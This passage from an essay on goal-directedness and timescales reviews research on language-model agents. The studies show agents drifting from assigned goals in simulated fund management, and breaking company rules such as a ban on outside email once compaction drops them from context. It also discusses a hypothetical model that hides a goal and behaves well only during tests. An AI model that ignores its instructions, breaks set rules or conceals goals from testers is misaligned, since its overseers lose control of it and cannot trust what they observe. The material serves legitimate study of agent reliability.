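|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 0.69 | +0.69 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

At 20 steps, the choice makes no difference to the total, so assuming that the policy's goal is a large catch doesn't help predict what it will do. At 1,000 steps, the policy reliably gets the worse result. The standard score counts this as evidence of a goal just as strong as reliably getting the better result, because both are equally unlikely to happen by accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of making the score negative when a policy does worse than chance. That seems necessary here, since otherwise the policy would appear strongly directed towards the long-run catch that it destroyed.

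The size of the difference doesn't affect the score. A utility that counts 19 steps gives +0.69, even though emptying the pond gains only 5 units, and one that counts 21 steps gives −0.69. If the policy emptied the pond in 80 per cent of runs, the scores would be +0.19 and −0.19.

An observer with no particular utility in mind can use the calculation to search a set of utilities for the highest score. With signed scores, every utility that counts fewer than 20 steps would tie for the highest. The search would therefore show only that the policy's horizon is shorter than 20 steps, which an observer who knew the rewards could already have inferred.

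When MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier to reach in an experiment on a small grid, the score fell because more policies did well by accident. Computing the score requires the observer to try other policies in the same environment, so a passive record isn't enough. The score also depends on the choice of outcomes, since any policy that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of performing its own actions.

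MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a policy can affect next week only through tomorrow, it must score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. An observer therefore doesn't have to wait a week to find evidence that the policy has a goal. The pond policy's choice affects later catches only through the fish it leaves behind. If the policy sustains the stock for the sake of its catch over 1,000 steps, an observer could see from many records of a single step that it reliably leaves 95 fish in the pond.

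Those short records wouldn't show whether the policy's goal was to leave fish or to get larger catches later. Kenton and colleagues would test this by making the remaining fish useless for later catches and seeing whether the policy still left them. A policy with fixed weights and no memory would leave them either way. Only retraining could show whether the policy had left the fish in order to catch more later.

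## Language-model agents on long tasks

Whatever goal the pond policy had was in its weights, so only retraining could change it. A language-model agent also runs with fixed weights, but its goal usually comes from a written instruction in its context, the text the model reads before each action. The software around the model, called a harness, adds a record of what the agent has done and seen so far. The agent can therefore lose its goal during a run even though its weights stay the same.

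An agent's run can be long in one unit and short in another. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and whether information stays available from one step or session to the next. In one experiment, an agent traded shares for 16 simulated years in a little over 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), about as much text as a short novel. The time window for such an agent could be measured in steps, tokens, simulated years or hours of computing.

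### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models run a simulated investment fund. They used a system message, the opening instruction that sets an agent's role, to tell the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each step, which represented one trading quarter, the agent received new prices and bought or sold shares. Some shares suited the profit goal and the rest suited the emissions goal, so the agent could not use the same money for both. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using 20 random seeds.

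In the first experiment, the agent traded for 30 quarters while receiving news articles and stakeholder emails that favoured the other goal. None of these messages contained a direct instruction to change its goal. The drift score is the proportion of available money that the agent put into the right stocks in a run without such pressure, minus the proportion it put there under pressure. If the proportion falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2.

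Agents with a plainly worded profit goal ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and those with a plainly worded emissions goal ended between 0.25 and 0.37. The drift nearly disappeared when the system message also described the goal as the agent's "one and only goal" and included an instruction to ignore the other. This makes it doubtful that the agents with plainly worded goals had lost them. A human fund manager whose instructions mention only profit, and who then receives many letters about pollution, might reasonably conclude that the owners care about both.

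The second experiment is harder to explain in that way. The system message gave the agent the lasting goal of minimising emissions, but told it to maximise profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. The researchers set the length of this first phase, up to 64 quarters, and ensured that each agent finished it with more than 95 per cent of its portfolio in profitable shares. They then watched for ten more quarters to see whether the agent switched to minimising emissions.

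An observer who saw only the first phase would have reason to attribute the goal of profit to every agent, including those that later switched. Seeing 64 quarters of that phase instead of 10 would strengthen the mistaken impression. An observer who cannot read the system message needs a record that continues past the switch, however long the first phase lasts.

All four models drifted more after longer first phases, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back even after 64, and in 240 runs its score for new investments never rose above zero. At worst, it was slightly slow to sell its old shares. The other models were also more likely to keep the wrong shares than to buy more of them. An observer who looked only at an agent's purchases could therefore conclude that it had switched back, even if its portfolio suggested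 otherwise.

Arike and colleagues then investigated why a longer first phase caused more drift. When they replaced the phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, most of the drift disappeared, so the amount of text was not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, the agents did worse the more of these replies the context contained. They also swapped first-phase records between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record, and Claude bought some of the wrong shares when it continued from GPT-4o mini's.

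Most of the correlations and differences in the last two tests were not statistically significant. If they are real, the agents were partly imitating what they found in their own records. An observer's notes on the ferry don't affect the ferry, but a language-model agent reads its record before every action. A long record of one kind of behaviour may therefore cause more of the same behaviour as well as being evidence about it.

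### Taking over another agent's record

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran the last two both with and without extended reasoning before each answer, and included GPT-4o mini for comparison. Each experiment used ten seeds and a more explicit system message. They measured drift from where the agent's money was at each step:

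drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right shares − money in the wrong shares) / total budget

The score is 0 when the whole budget is in the right shares and 1 when it is all in the wrong ones. It measures the agent's holdings at one point in time, while the earlier score added up the whole run. Suppose one agent holds the right shares for 20 quarters and then the wrong ones for 10, while another holds the wrong ones for 10 quarters and then the right ones for 20. Both have an average drift of 0.33 over the run, but the first agent ends with a new score of 1 and the second with 0.

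The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure to abandon the profit goal. The researchers then gave each model the record of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let it manage the fund for another ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model generally drifted further. Claude and Gemini with extended reasoning usually identified the right goal but did not fully act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. Because every model received the same record, some of these results may be due to peculiarities of that run.

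The takeover is a perturbation, and returning to the profit goal afterward is the kind of persistence that counts under Nagel's test. GPT-5.1 recovered within the ten quarters, but that period was too short to distinguish a model that recovers slowly from one that never does, or to show whether a growing deviation would eventually stop growing.

In a harder case, models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had spent 32 quarters on a temporary emissions goal and another ten failing to switch properly to profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others put new money into profitable shares but did not sell the old shares.

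In another experiment, each model continued its own record. It pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers edited the system message at the top of the context to specify the emissions goal for the last ten. The incoming messages always argued against the current goal, so they opposed profit before the change and favoured it afterwards. The GPT and Gemini models switched. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude model consistently kept pursuing profit, although Claude with extended reasoning was good at switching. Almost every run followed one goal or the other completely.

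An agent that keeps seeking profit has failed to follow its instructions. But an observer who could see only its trades and incoming messages would say that it had kept the same goal for 25 quarters, despite pressure to give it up during the first 15. A drift score measures departure from an assigned goal, so a high score can mean either that the agent has no settled goal or that it is keeping to a different one.

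Menon and colleagues also tested the models in a simulated hospital emergency room, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients first and the pressure was to put the sickest patients first. When the models took over from GPT-4o mini, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. The researchers think this is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The same model can recover from another agent's drift in one task and continue it in another, so a result from the trading simulation is weak evidence about other tasks.

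### Rules that a summary leaves out

In both trading experiments, the agent could read its whole record. On longer tasks, the record no longer fits in the context, so the harness replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether rules given to an agent survive compaction.

In one scenario, an early message forbids the agent from emailing anyone outside the company. The agent works through a long series of unrelated tasks, the harness summarises the history, and a user then asks for an email to an outside address. A program checks where the agent sends the email. Chen ran nine such scenarios three times in each condition with seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, totalling 1,323 episodes.

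No model broke the rule while it was still in the context. After compaction, the models broke it in 30 per cent of episodes, and rates ranged from 0 per cent for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When Chen gave no rule, the models took the forbidden action in 47 per cent of episodes.

There is good evidence that the summary is responsible. Three AI judges from different model families checked whether the rule was still present in 81 of the compacted episodes. The agents never broke the rule in the 18 episodes where most judges found it, but broke it in 40 per cent of the other 63. GLM-5.1 obeyed the rule when given a full record of 5,900 tokens, but broke it 60 per cent of the time after reading a summary that omitted it. When Chen put the rule back into that summary, GLM-5.1 obeyed it again.

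Chen also had some models act on summaries written by other models. GLM-5.1, which had seemed immune, broke the rules in 53 per cent of episodes when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries. When the three models in this test worked from GLM-5.1's summaries, none broke the rules in more than 13 per cent of episodes. The models therefore differed in the main experiment largely because some summarised better than others.

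Compaction had no effect when the rule was in the system message, which many harnesses keep in full. It raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user, and by 45 when it came from the agent's stored notes. The effect also depended on what the rule forbade. Violations rose by 50 points for a company's own rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for actions that training already discourages, such as revealing a customer's social security number. An agent can thus hold some aims in its weights and others only in its context, and a summary can remove only those in the context.

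This differs from goal drift, which is gradual. A record that ended just before the compaction would show an obedient agent, while one that began just after it would show an agent that had apparently never had the rule. The change resembles someone turning a thermostat's dial more than a thermostat wearing out. It is also easy to reverse: violations fell to zero when the harness reinserted the rule after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens. Chen deliberately made the summaries short, so the 30 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often working agents lose their rules. Violations rose from 7 to 28 per cent as the summary limit tightened from 300 words to 15.

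A harness can also store a plan in ordinary computer code. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, built an agent for puzzle games that works this way. The agent never abandoned its plan while the store was on, but abandoned it at essentially every step once the store was off. This is unsurprising, because with the store off the program worked out the plan without showing it to the agent. The result comes from a few runs of one game, and the agent never completed a level.

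### Running a business

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models manage a simulated vending-machine business in runs of more than 20 million tokens. The more capable models made a profit in most runs, but some of their runs collapsed, and the collapses had no clear link to when the context filled up. Menon and colleagues cite the work as evidence that models vary greatly in their ability to follow a complex goal for a long time.

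If collapse doesn't depend on the context filling up, the risk may be present throughout a run. Suppose that eight runs in ten survive 200 simulated days, that the risk is the same every day, and that a collapsed business never recovers. Only about one ten-day record in 90 would then contain a collapse, and almost any observer would judge the agent reliable. After 1,000 days, only a third of the businesses would still be operating. As with Kramers' particle, a long period of success would not mean that the agent had become safer, or that a collapse was due.

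A bankrupt vending business is also weak evidence that the agent stopped trying to make money, just as the fines at Wells Fargo were weak evidence about what its leaders wanted. An agent that misjudges when its stock will arrive may lose everything while still pursuing profit. To find out whether the agent gave up the goal, an observer has to look at what it did after things went wrong. It probably still had the goal if it kept ordering, pricing and checking its balance, but probably not if it stopped running the machine and wrote about something else for the next thousand messages.

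### Whether a model repeats its mistakes

A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time, while a model with no settled goal should fail in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to study errors. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

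error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how widely its results spread around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose a programming task has ten automatic tests, and two agents each pass eight of them, giving both an error of 0.2. The first agent fails the same two tests in every run, so its variance and variance share are both zero. The second fails a random pair in each run, so each test has an 80 per cent chance of passing. This gives a squared bias of 0.04, a variance of 0.16 and a variance share of 0.8.

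For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula for probabilities:

error = D(y‖f̄) + average of D(f̄‖f)

Here y assigns the right answer a probability of 1, and f is the model's probabilities in one attempt. f̄ is the geometric mean of f over all attempts, rescaled to sum to 1. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If a model gives the right one of two answers a probability of 0.9 in half its attempts and 0.1 in the other half, the bias term is 0.69, the variance term is 0.51, and the variance share is 42 per cent.

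Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The questions came from two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (science) and MMLU (general knowledge); SWE-bench, in which agents fix bugs in real software; and a set of AI safety questions. In every case, the variance share was higher for questions on which the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

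Models often reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that were longer than the median for that question had a clearly higher variance share than shorter ones, although they were about as accurate. But the extra length may not have caused the inconsistency. When the researchers set a larger reasoning budget, the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, whereas it should have risen if long reasoning itself made results inconsistent. A more likely explanation is that models reason for longer when they are already unsure. Similarly, the amount of text in the trading experiment mattered less than its content.

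Larger Qwen3 models had a lower variance share than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small language models of different sizes to imitate an optimizer that takes fixed-length steps down a bowl-shaped surface, much steeper in some directions than in others. The models had to predict each next step from the current position. When a model followed its own predictions, the variance share rose with each step. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, but bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. The researchers conclude that these models learned the right objective faster than they learned to carry out a long sequence of steps reliably.

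Averaging several attempts reduces the variance without changing the bias. In one experiment, o4-mini answered each GPQA question 320 times, and the variance of an average was inversely proportional to the number of answers in it. With the squared bias of 0.04 and variance of 0.16 from the programming example, averaging four attempts would reduce the variance's share of the error from 0.8 to 0.5, and averaging 32 would reduce it to 0.11. An agent that acts in the world usually can't do this, because it can't take the same action 32 times and average the results.

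### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

Hägele and colleagues suggested that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the paper gave an ordinary word a technical meaning but drew conclusions from its ordinary meaning. The paper measures the share of error that comes from variance, which doesn't show how often a model fails. That share can be near 1 for a model that rarely errs, and it is zero for a broken program that gives the same answer to everything.

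The programming example supports this objection. If an agent fails at random, with the same chance of passing every test, its variance share equals its pass rate. Raising the pass rate from 80 to 99 per cent would therefore raise the share from 0.8 to 0.99, even though the agent's work had become far more consistent. The same arithmetic weakens another complaint in the comments, that the main result is obvious because harder tasks cause more mistakes. More random failures would lower the share, to 0.5 if the agent passed only half the tests.

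A co-author of the paper replied under the post that "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The co-author also distinguished consistency across samples from whether a model's errors within a single transcript are related, which the study did not measure. The current version of the paper says "error-incoherence" where its original abstract said "incoherence", and Hägele and colleagues revised the accompanying blog post.

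In a second reply, in the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, another author accepted that the blog post had been careless but defended the study. This author argued that companies work hard to reduce their models' error rates but don't try to change how much of the error is variance, so the ratio is still worth measuring. The author also thought measured trends would predict the behaviour of much more capable systems better than thought experiments would.

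The critic worried about a model that hides a goal and behaves well during tests. The author answered that such a model would count as biased, since it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted. This is true if the record includes the times when the model acts on the goal. But if the record covers only tests in which the model behaves well, the hidden goal adds nothing to bias or variance, and all the measured error comes from ordinary mistakes.

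Two other posts accept the measurements but question what they mean. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the results also fit a plausible explanation unrelated to the particular models tested. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the variance share combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. If so, two models with the same variance share could need different remedies.

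### Variation between runs and goals within a run

The study's measure compares separate runs, but people who ask whether an agent has a goal are usually asking about its behavior within one run. Runs can differ widely even when the behavior within each one looks goal-directed. For example, a particle released at the top of the ridge between two equal wells ends up in each well half the time, so the variance between runs is as high as it can be. Yet within each run, the particle soon settles into one well and returns to it after every small push. Conversely, a program that plays back a fixed list of commands behaves identically in every run but has no goal.

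Researchers can separate these cases because they can copy an agent. Suppose an agent should do one thing but always does either X or Y instead. Researchers can run it many times from the start, then stop one run halfway and continue it many times from that point with the same context and surroundings. If they score X as 0 and Y as 1, an even split between the two has a variance of 0.25.

| Agent | Variance between fresh runs | Variance between continuations of one run | After a disturbance |
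|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues X every time | 0 | 0 | Returns to X |
| Picks X or Y at random at the start and keeps to it | 0.25 | 0 | Returns to its choice |
| Keeps choosing again at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | No settled direction |
| Plays back a fixed list of actions that leads to X | 0 | 0 | Misses X |

The continuations can distinguish an agent that keeps to a random choice from one that keeps choosing again, which variance between fresh runs can't do. But they can't distinguish an agent that pursues X from one that plays back a list of actions. That requires a disturbance, such as moving something the agent needs.

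The trading experiments suggest how an agent could choose a goal at random and then keep to it. An agent that happens to buy one kind of share early on then reads a record full of such purchases, and several models tended to continue whatever their record contained. A commenter on the LessWrong post doubted that a random choice would last, because an agent with so little determining its goal would probably choose a different one the next day. That may be right for an agent that has to work out its goal afresh each time. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system message, nearly every run followed one goal completely. If a model's ten runs split evenly between the two goals, its variance between runs would be at its maximum, even though each run was consistent.

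So the rise in variance share with longer reasoning doesn't show that an agent loses its goal during a run. The second author's reply claimed that a model with high variance and low bias would not pursue an unintended goal consistently "across instances, or across time". The measurements support the claim about instances, but the claim about time needs evidence from within runs, such as the continuations in the table.

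Variation between runs can also be part of pursuing a goal well. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to choose moves at random, so a perfect player would play differently each time. *E. coli* likewise takes a different path up the same gradient every time. In both cases the variation that matters is in the outcomes, but even a perfect player's outcomes will vary, because a perfect strategy doesn't win every game.

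### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best-known figure for how long AI agents can work. It gives models tasks that take skilled people known amounts of time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. This figure is easy to mistake for the length of time an agent can hold a goal.

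Menon and colleagues cite METR's 2025 finding that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). It reported its highest published value, 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current tasks are not suited to them.

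The 16 hours refer to how long the task would take a person. The model may need much more or much less time, and the horizon would stay the same if its computers ran twice as fast. The figure is the task length at which the model succeeds as often as it fails, not a running time after which its behavior changes. The model fails some shorter tasks and completes some longer ones.

A failure also doesn't show that the model lost its goal. It might have pursued the goal to the end but lacked the skill to achieve it. A thermostat can hold its target temperature for years, but it would fail every task METR sets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its emissions goal after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, but each quarter's decision was fairly easy, so its persistence doesn't imply a long time horizon.

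Success on a long task is better evidence of goal-directedness. A model that completes a task that would take a human 16 hours, without help, has probably kept its steps directed at the result for most of the run. But the run ends when the task does, so it doesn't show what the model would do in the following week. Each task also has one clear goal, whereas an agent that runs a business for months gets new requests, conflicting messages and repeated summaries of its own history. Arike and colleagues, Menon and colleagues, and Chen found departures from instructions under these conditions.

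### From the models of 2025 to those of late 2026

None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. Arike and colleagues tested models from 2024 and warned against using their simulation to compare later ones, because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Menon and colleagues soon confirmed this when they found almost no drift in models from 2025 on the basic test, so drift scores go out of date quickly. Susceptibility to another agent's record persisted in newer models, but GPT-5.1 resisted it in every version of the trading experiment, and later models may well do the same.

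The loss of rules in summaries seems more likely to persist, because it depends on the harness as much as on the model. Even a very capable agent can't reliably obey an arbitrary spending limit that is no longer in its context and that it can't look up. More capable models may write better summaries, as GLM-5.1 did, and developers can keep rules out of the part that the harness summarises. But agents that run for months will go through many more compactions than the single one Chen tested. If each compaction had a 1 per cent chance of permanently dropping a given rule, the rule would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 of them.

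Changes in the variance share are harder to predict. Hägele and colleagues describe their models as frontier systems of summer 2025, and they did not test why the share rises with length. Rising time horizons show that newer models fail less often at tasks of a given length, but not whether the remaining failures are more alike or less alike. One commenter thought the idea implausible because companies are training models to stay coherent for longer. That training could reduce bias and variance in proportion, leaving the share unchanged. Repeating the study with newer models on the same questions would show how the share has changed, provided the models still get some of the questions wrong.

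## Five ways to pick out one timescale as the right one

The ferry heads for the east bank over half an hour and keeps to a timetable over a day. Someone who thinks that processes have real goals may want to know which of these is the ferry's goal. The alternative is that a process has a goal only relative to a timescale, just as an object has a speed only relative to a frame of reference. On this view, "the ferry is heading for the east bank" is incomplete without a timescale such as "in this half-hour".

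*Informational architecture across non-living and living collectives* points out that researchers can analyse the causes at work in a complex system at many scales of space and time, and that it is often unclear which scale they should prefer, if any. Goals present a similar choice, with five main candidates for the right timescale: the system's own relaxation times, the timescale at which some measure is highest, the one that allows the shortest accurate description, the time horizon that the system itself represents, and the one that suits the purpose of whoever attributes the goal.

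### The system's own relaxation times

A system's relaxation time depends on how the system moves and not on who is watching, so it looks like the least subjective choice. The time window would have to be long enough for the system to recover from a small push, but short enough that it doesn't move on to another target.

This works well for the smoothly regulated room, where errors decay with a time constant of about two hours. A ten-hour window is long enough to show the room returning to its set temperature, and the attribution then holds for years, until the equipment fails.

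It also works for the salmon. Suppose a flood carries a fish downstream, the fish makes up the lost distance in three days, and its whole journey takes four months. Any window between about two weeks and three months then shows the fish recovering from setbacks on its way to its home stream. Unlike measures based on viability, this approach lets an observer attribute the goal of reaching that stream without deciding whether spawning is good for the fish.

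The particle in two wells is harder because it has more than one suitable range. If it starts in the shallow well, windows from 2 seconds to 40 minutes support naming the shallow well as its target, and windows from 18 hours to 4 days support naming the deep one. Choosing the wider range (by ratio) doesn't help, because the answer then depends on where the particle starts, and a target is supposed to be the same from many starting points. This rule gives the shallow well for a particle that starts there, but it gives the deep well for a particle that starts in the deep well, which has a single range from 2 seconds to 4 days.

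A defender of the proposal can give up looking for one timescale and use relaxation times to rule out bad observation windows. Six hours is a bad window for this particle, because identical particles give different results over that time. In a disordered material with no gap between its relaxation times, every window may be bad. Ruling out windows is less than the proposal promised, but it is still useful because the reasons for excluding them don't depend on the observer.

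Relaxation times also can't show whether a process has a goal. A cup of hot tea cools to room temperature in an hour or two, and does so again if reheated. An observer can use relaxation times to decide how long to watch, but needs other reasons to say that the tea has no goal and the salmon does.

### The timescale at which a measure peaks

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's value of information depends on the time τ, on where the scientist draws the boundary around the system, and on the starting conditions. They call these choices "subjective", but suggest making them more "objectively" by searching for the combination that gives the highest value. They also suggest that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it scores highly on such a measure. Searching this way would therefore identify both the agents and the timescales that suit them.

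We can try this on their example of birds that remember where they hid their food. Suppose the birds eat their stores over ten months, and each month 95 in 100 survive if they remember the places and 75 in 100 if they don't. Afterwards both groups survive equally well. If each death adds 100 bits of entropy, as in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's model, the memory's value is about 0.8 bits when τ is one day, 56 bits at seven months and 0.2 bits at ten years. After one day hardly any birds have starved, and after ten years nearly all are dead whether or not they remembered. Seven months, where the value peaks, seems a reasonable timescale for asking what a bird's memory is for.

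However, Kolchinsky and Wolpert also define measures other than the value of information. One is the amount of semantic information, which is the smallest part of the system's information that it needs to keep its viability unchanged. In their model of an agent looking for food in five places, the agent starts with 2.32 bits about where the food is, but only 1.37 bits matter, because it can immediately reach food in any of the three middle places. Another measure is the thermodynamic multiplier, which is the value of the information divided by the number of bits the system starts with. In the same model, each of those bits adds about 9.5 bits of viability.

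For the birds, these measures pick out different timescales. The multiplier peaks at seven months, when the value does, because the number of bits at the start doesn't depend on τ. But knowing where the last store is makes no difference until a bird needs that store in the tenth month, so the amount of semantic information keeps rising until then and stays level afterwards. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave the question of which measure best identifies agents to future work.

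Choosing the timescale with the highest value can also hide harm. For the agent that moves away from its food, the value is −13.7 bits at τ = 5 but close to zero at a shorter τ. An observer who maximised the value would choose the shorter τ and conclude that the information was harmless. The same would happen with the salmon's spawning cues if following them shortens its life.

One fix is to look for the largest absolute value, which gives a τ of at least five steps for this agent. Another is to use the amount of semantic information, since Kolchinsky and Wolpert define it to include harmful information. Both fixes seem sensible, but we make them because we already think a short τ gives the wrong answer here, and we can't get that judgement from the maximum alone.

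#### Causal emergence and the sampling interval

A similar search could choose the sampling interval instead of the time window. In *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) used a measure called effective information. To calculate it, one puts a system into each of its possible states equally often and measures how many bits of information its next state gives about its starting state. They showed that effective information can be higher for a coarse description, which groups states, time steps or both, than for a detailed one. They called this causal emergence.

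Effective information is appealing partly because no one has to decide what to predict. *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information* (2011) uses it because it depends only on how the process works, and objects to accounts in which emergence also depends on the scientist's model.

However, the measure has several equal peaks for the on-off thermostat. In steady weather, the heater is on for 20 minutes and then off for 20. Suppose an observer records only whether the heater is on.

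| Sampling interval | What happens to a heater that is on | Effective information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | On at the next reading in 95 cases out of 100 | 0.71 bits |
| 10 minutes | On at the next reading in half of all cases | 0 |
| 20 minutes | Always off at the next reading | 1 bit |
| 40 minutes | Always on at the next reading | 1 bit |

Readings taken every 20 minutes and every 40 minutes tie for the highest effective information, because each reading determines the next equally well at both intervals. The measure therefore can't be used to choose between them, even though an observer sees the heater switching at the 20-minute interval and never sees it switch at the 40-minute one.

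Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, criticizes the 2013 theory for identifying only one scale. His new version starts from the most detailed description, groups states step by step, and scores each step by how much it strengthens the causal relationships. In one eight-state system, the most detailed description contributes 0.14 of a total score of 0.41, the coarsest useful one contributes 0.18, and those in between contribute the rest. The theory can still single out one scale for someone who needs one, but Hoel thinks each scale alone is like a flat slice of a solid object. His examples group states rather than time steps. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018), in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, included descriptions that span several time steps, but used a different measure, integrated information.

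*Consilience in Causation* reports that causal emergence appears under many measures of causation, which makes it unlikely to be a quirk of one formula. But different measures can give different results for the same system, so the choice of measure matters here too. Hoel gives an example with two groups of interchangeable states, in which effective information shows no emergence and his newer measure shows a good deal.

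A more serious problem for someone attributing goals is that effective information is lower when a system reaches the same target from many starting points, because an observer then can't tell from its final state where it began. If we describe the particle only by which well it is in, effective information is about 0.91 bits for readings ten minutes apart and practically zero for readings two days apart. Yet a two-day record, unlike a ten-minute one, gives an observer good reason to name the deep well as the target from both starting points. Maximising effective information can therefore lead an observer away from the intervals at which a target shows. This is no criticism of the theory, since Hoel and his colleagues did not offer the measure as a test for goals.

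### The best prediction for the shortest description

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argued that data contain a pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing every item. The description may contain errors, as long as it saves enough space to make up for them. On this view, interpreting someone as acting on beliefs and desires means finding such a pattern in what they do. One could then choose the timescale at which describing a goal predicts the most in the fewest words.

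The demon that sorts gas molecules only on weekdays shows how this would work. An observer who notes once a day whether the gas is shrinking into the left chamber can use the rule "it always shrinks" and list the exceptions. Two days in seven are exceptions, so the list takes about 0.86 bits a day. If adding "except at weekends" to the rule takes 20 bits, the longer rule becomes the better description once the record exceeds about 23 days, because it then saves more bits than it adds.

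But 23 days is just the point at which one description overtakes another, not the right time window for the demon. It would be 46 days if the extra words were twice as long. The proposal also seems circular, because an observer needs a record before comparing descriptions of it, and the observer was trying to choose the length of that record.

A defender can reply that the longer description includes the shorter one. Someone who knows about the weekends can still predict any Tuesday, so the observer loses nothing by using the longest record available. For the woman who chooses between 100 and 120, listing her 24 choices one by one takes 24 bits. The rule "she picks the 120" has twelve exceptions, and recording where they fall takes about 21 bits, so the rule saves almost nothing. The rule "she takes the 100 if she can have it now and otherwise picks the 120" has no exceptions. The best description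 therefore covers both the month and the evening without favouring either.

That result is attractive, but it doesn't make one timescale right, because it replaces two goals at two timescales with one rule that includes both. It also doesn't always give a single best answer. Dennett imagines two observers who find different patterns in the same data. Their patterns have different error rates, yet both observers could make money by betting on what comes next. He thinks there may be no further fact about which pattern is the real one. A simple rule with many errors may do as well overall as a complicated rule with few, and which is better then depends on how much errors matter to the person using the rule.

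### The horizon that the system represents

If a system represents the future in some way, a natural timescale to use might be how far ahead it looks. *Carving teleology at its joints* (Beni and Friston, 2024) uses this idea to separate planning from simpler kinds of goal-directedness. It starts from the free energy principle, a theory on which organisms behave as if they were keeping their observations close to what they expect. The expectations come from a generative model, which gives the probability of each observation for each possible state of the world. Variational free energy, the quantity that stays low, is never smaller than the surprise of an observation under the model.

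A cup of tea cooling in a cold room fits this mathematics, but describing it requires no expectations about the future. A person who adds cold milk, however, acts on what she thinks the milk will do. Beni and Friston describe her choice with a second quantity, expected free energy, which is how bad an action's outcome is expected to be minus the information the action is likely to bring. A cautious sip might scald her, but she also learns from it how hot the tea is. They say her model has temporal depth because it covers what would happen under actions she has not yet taken. They think evolution, like the tea, lacks this depth, however well it produces useful traits.

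Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, draws a similar boundary in space as well as time. A system's "cognitive light cone" extends to the most distant events it can measure and try to affect. A tick's cone covers little beyond its immediate surroundings. A dog remembers a lot but can't be made to care about what will happen in two weeks, while people plan for decades.

For a person, the represented horizon is good evidence. The woman choosing between two payments can say that she is thinking about next week, and the forester can say that the oaks are meant for fifty years from now. The represented horizon is much less helpful for *E. coli*. Nothing in the cell seems to represent anything beyond its current run of about a second, but an observer needs minutes to see it climb a gradient. Here the proposal wrongly equates the goal horizon with the time window, and a window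 as short as the cell's horizon would hide its goal.

Suppose the pond policy was trained at γ = 0.99 and simply takes five fish whenever it sees a full pond. Its behaviour fits an effective horizon of 100 steps because future rewards shaped its weights during training, but its network may not represent even the next step.

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, gives experimental evidence that a creature may need very little representation of its world to behave successfully. Her simulated creatures had tiny neural networks and evolved to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 populations had produced a creature that never failed. About half of these creatures had networks with feedback connections, while in the rest signals only ran forwards. In a similar task, even creatures with larger networks held only about 0.6 bits of information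 about the blocks beyond what their sensors were showing at the time.

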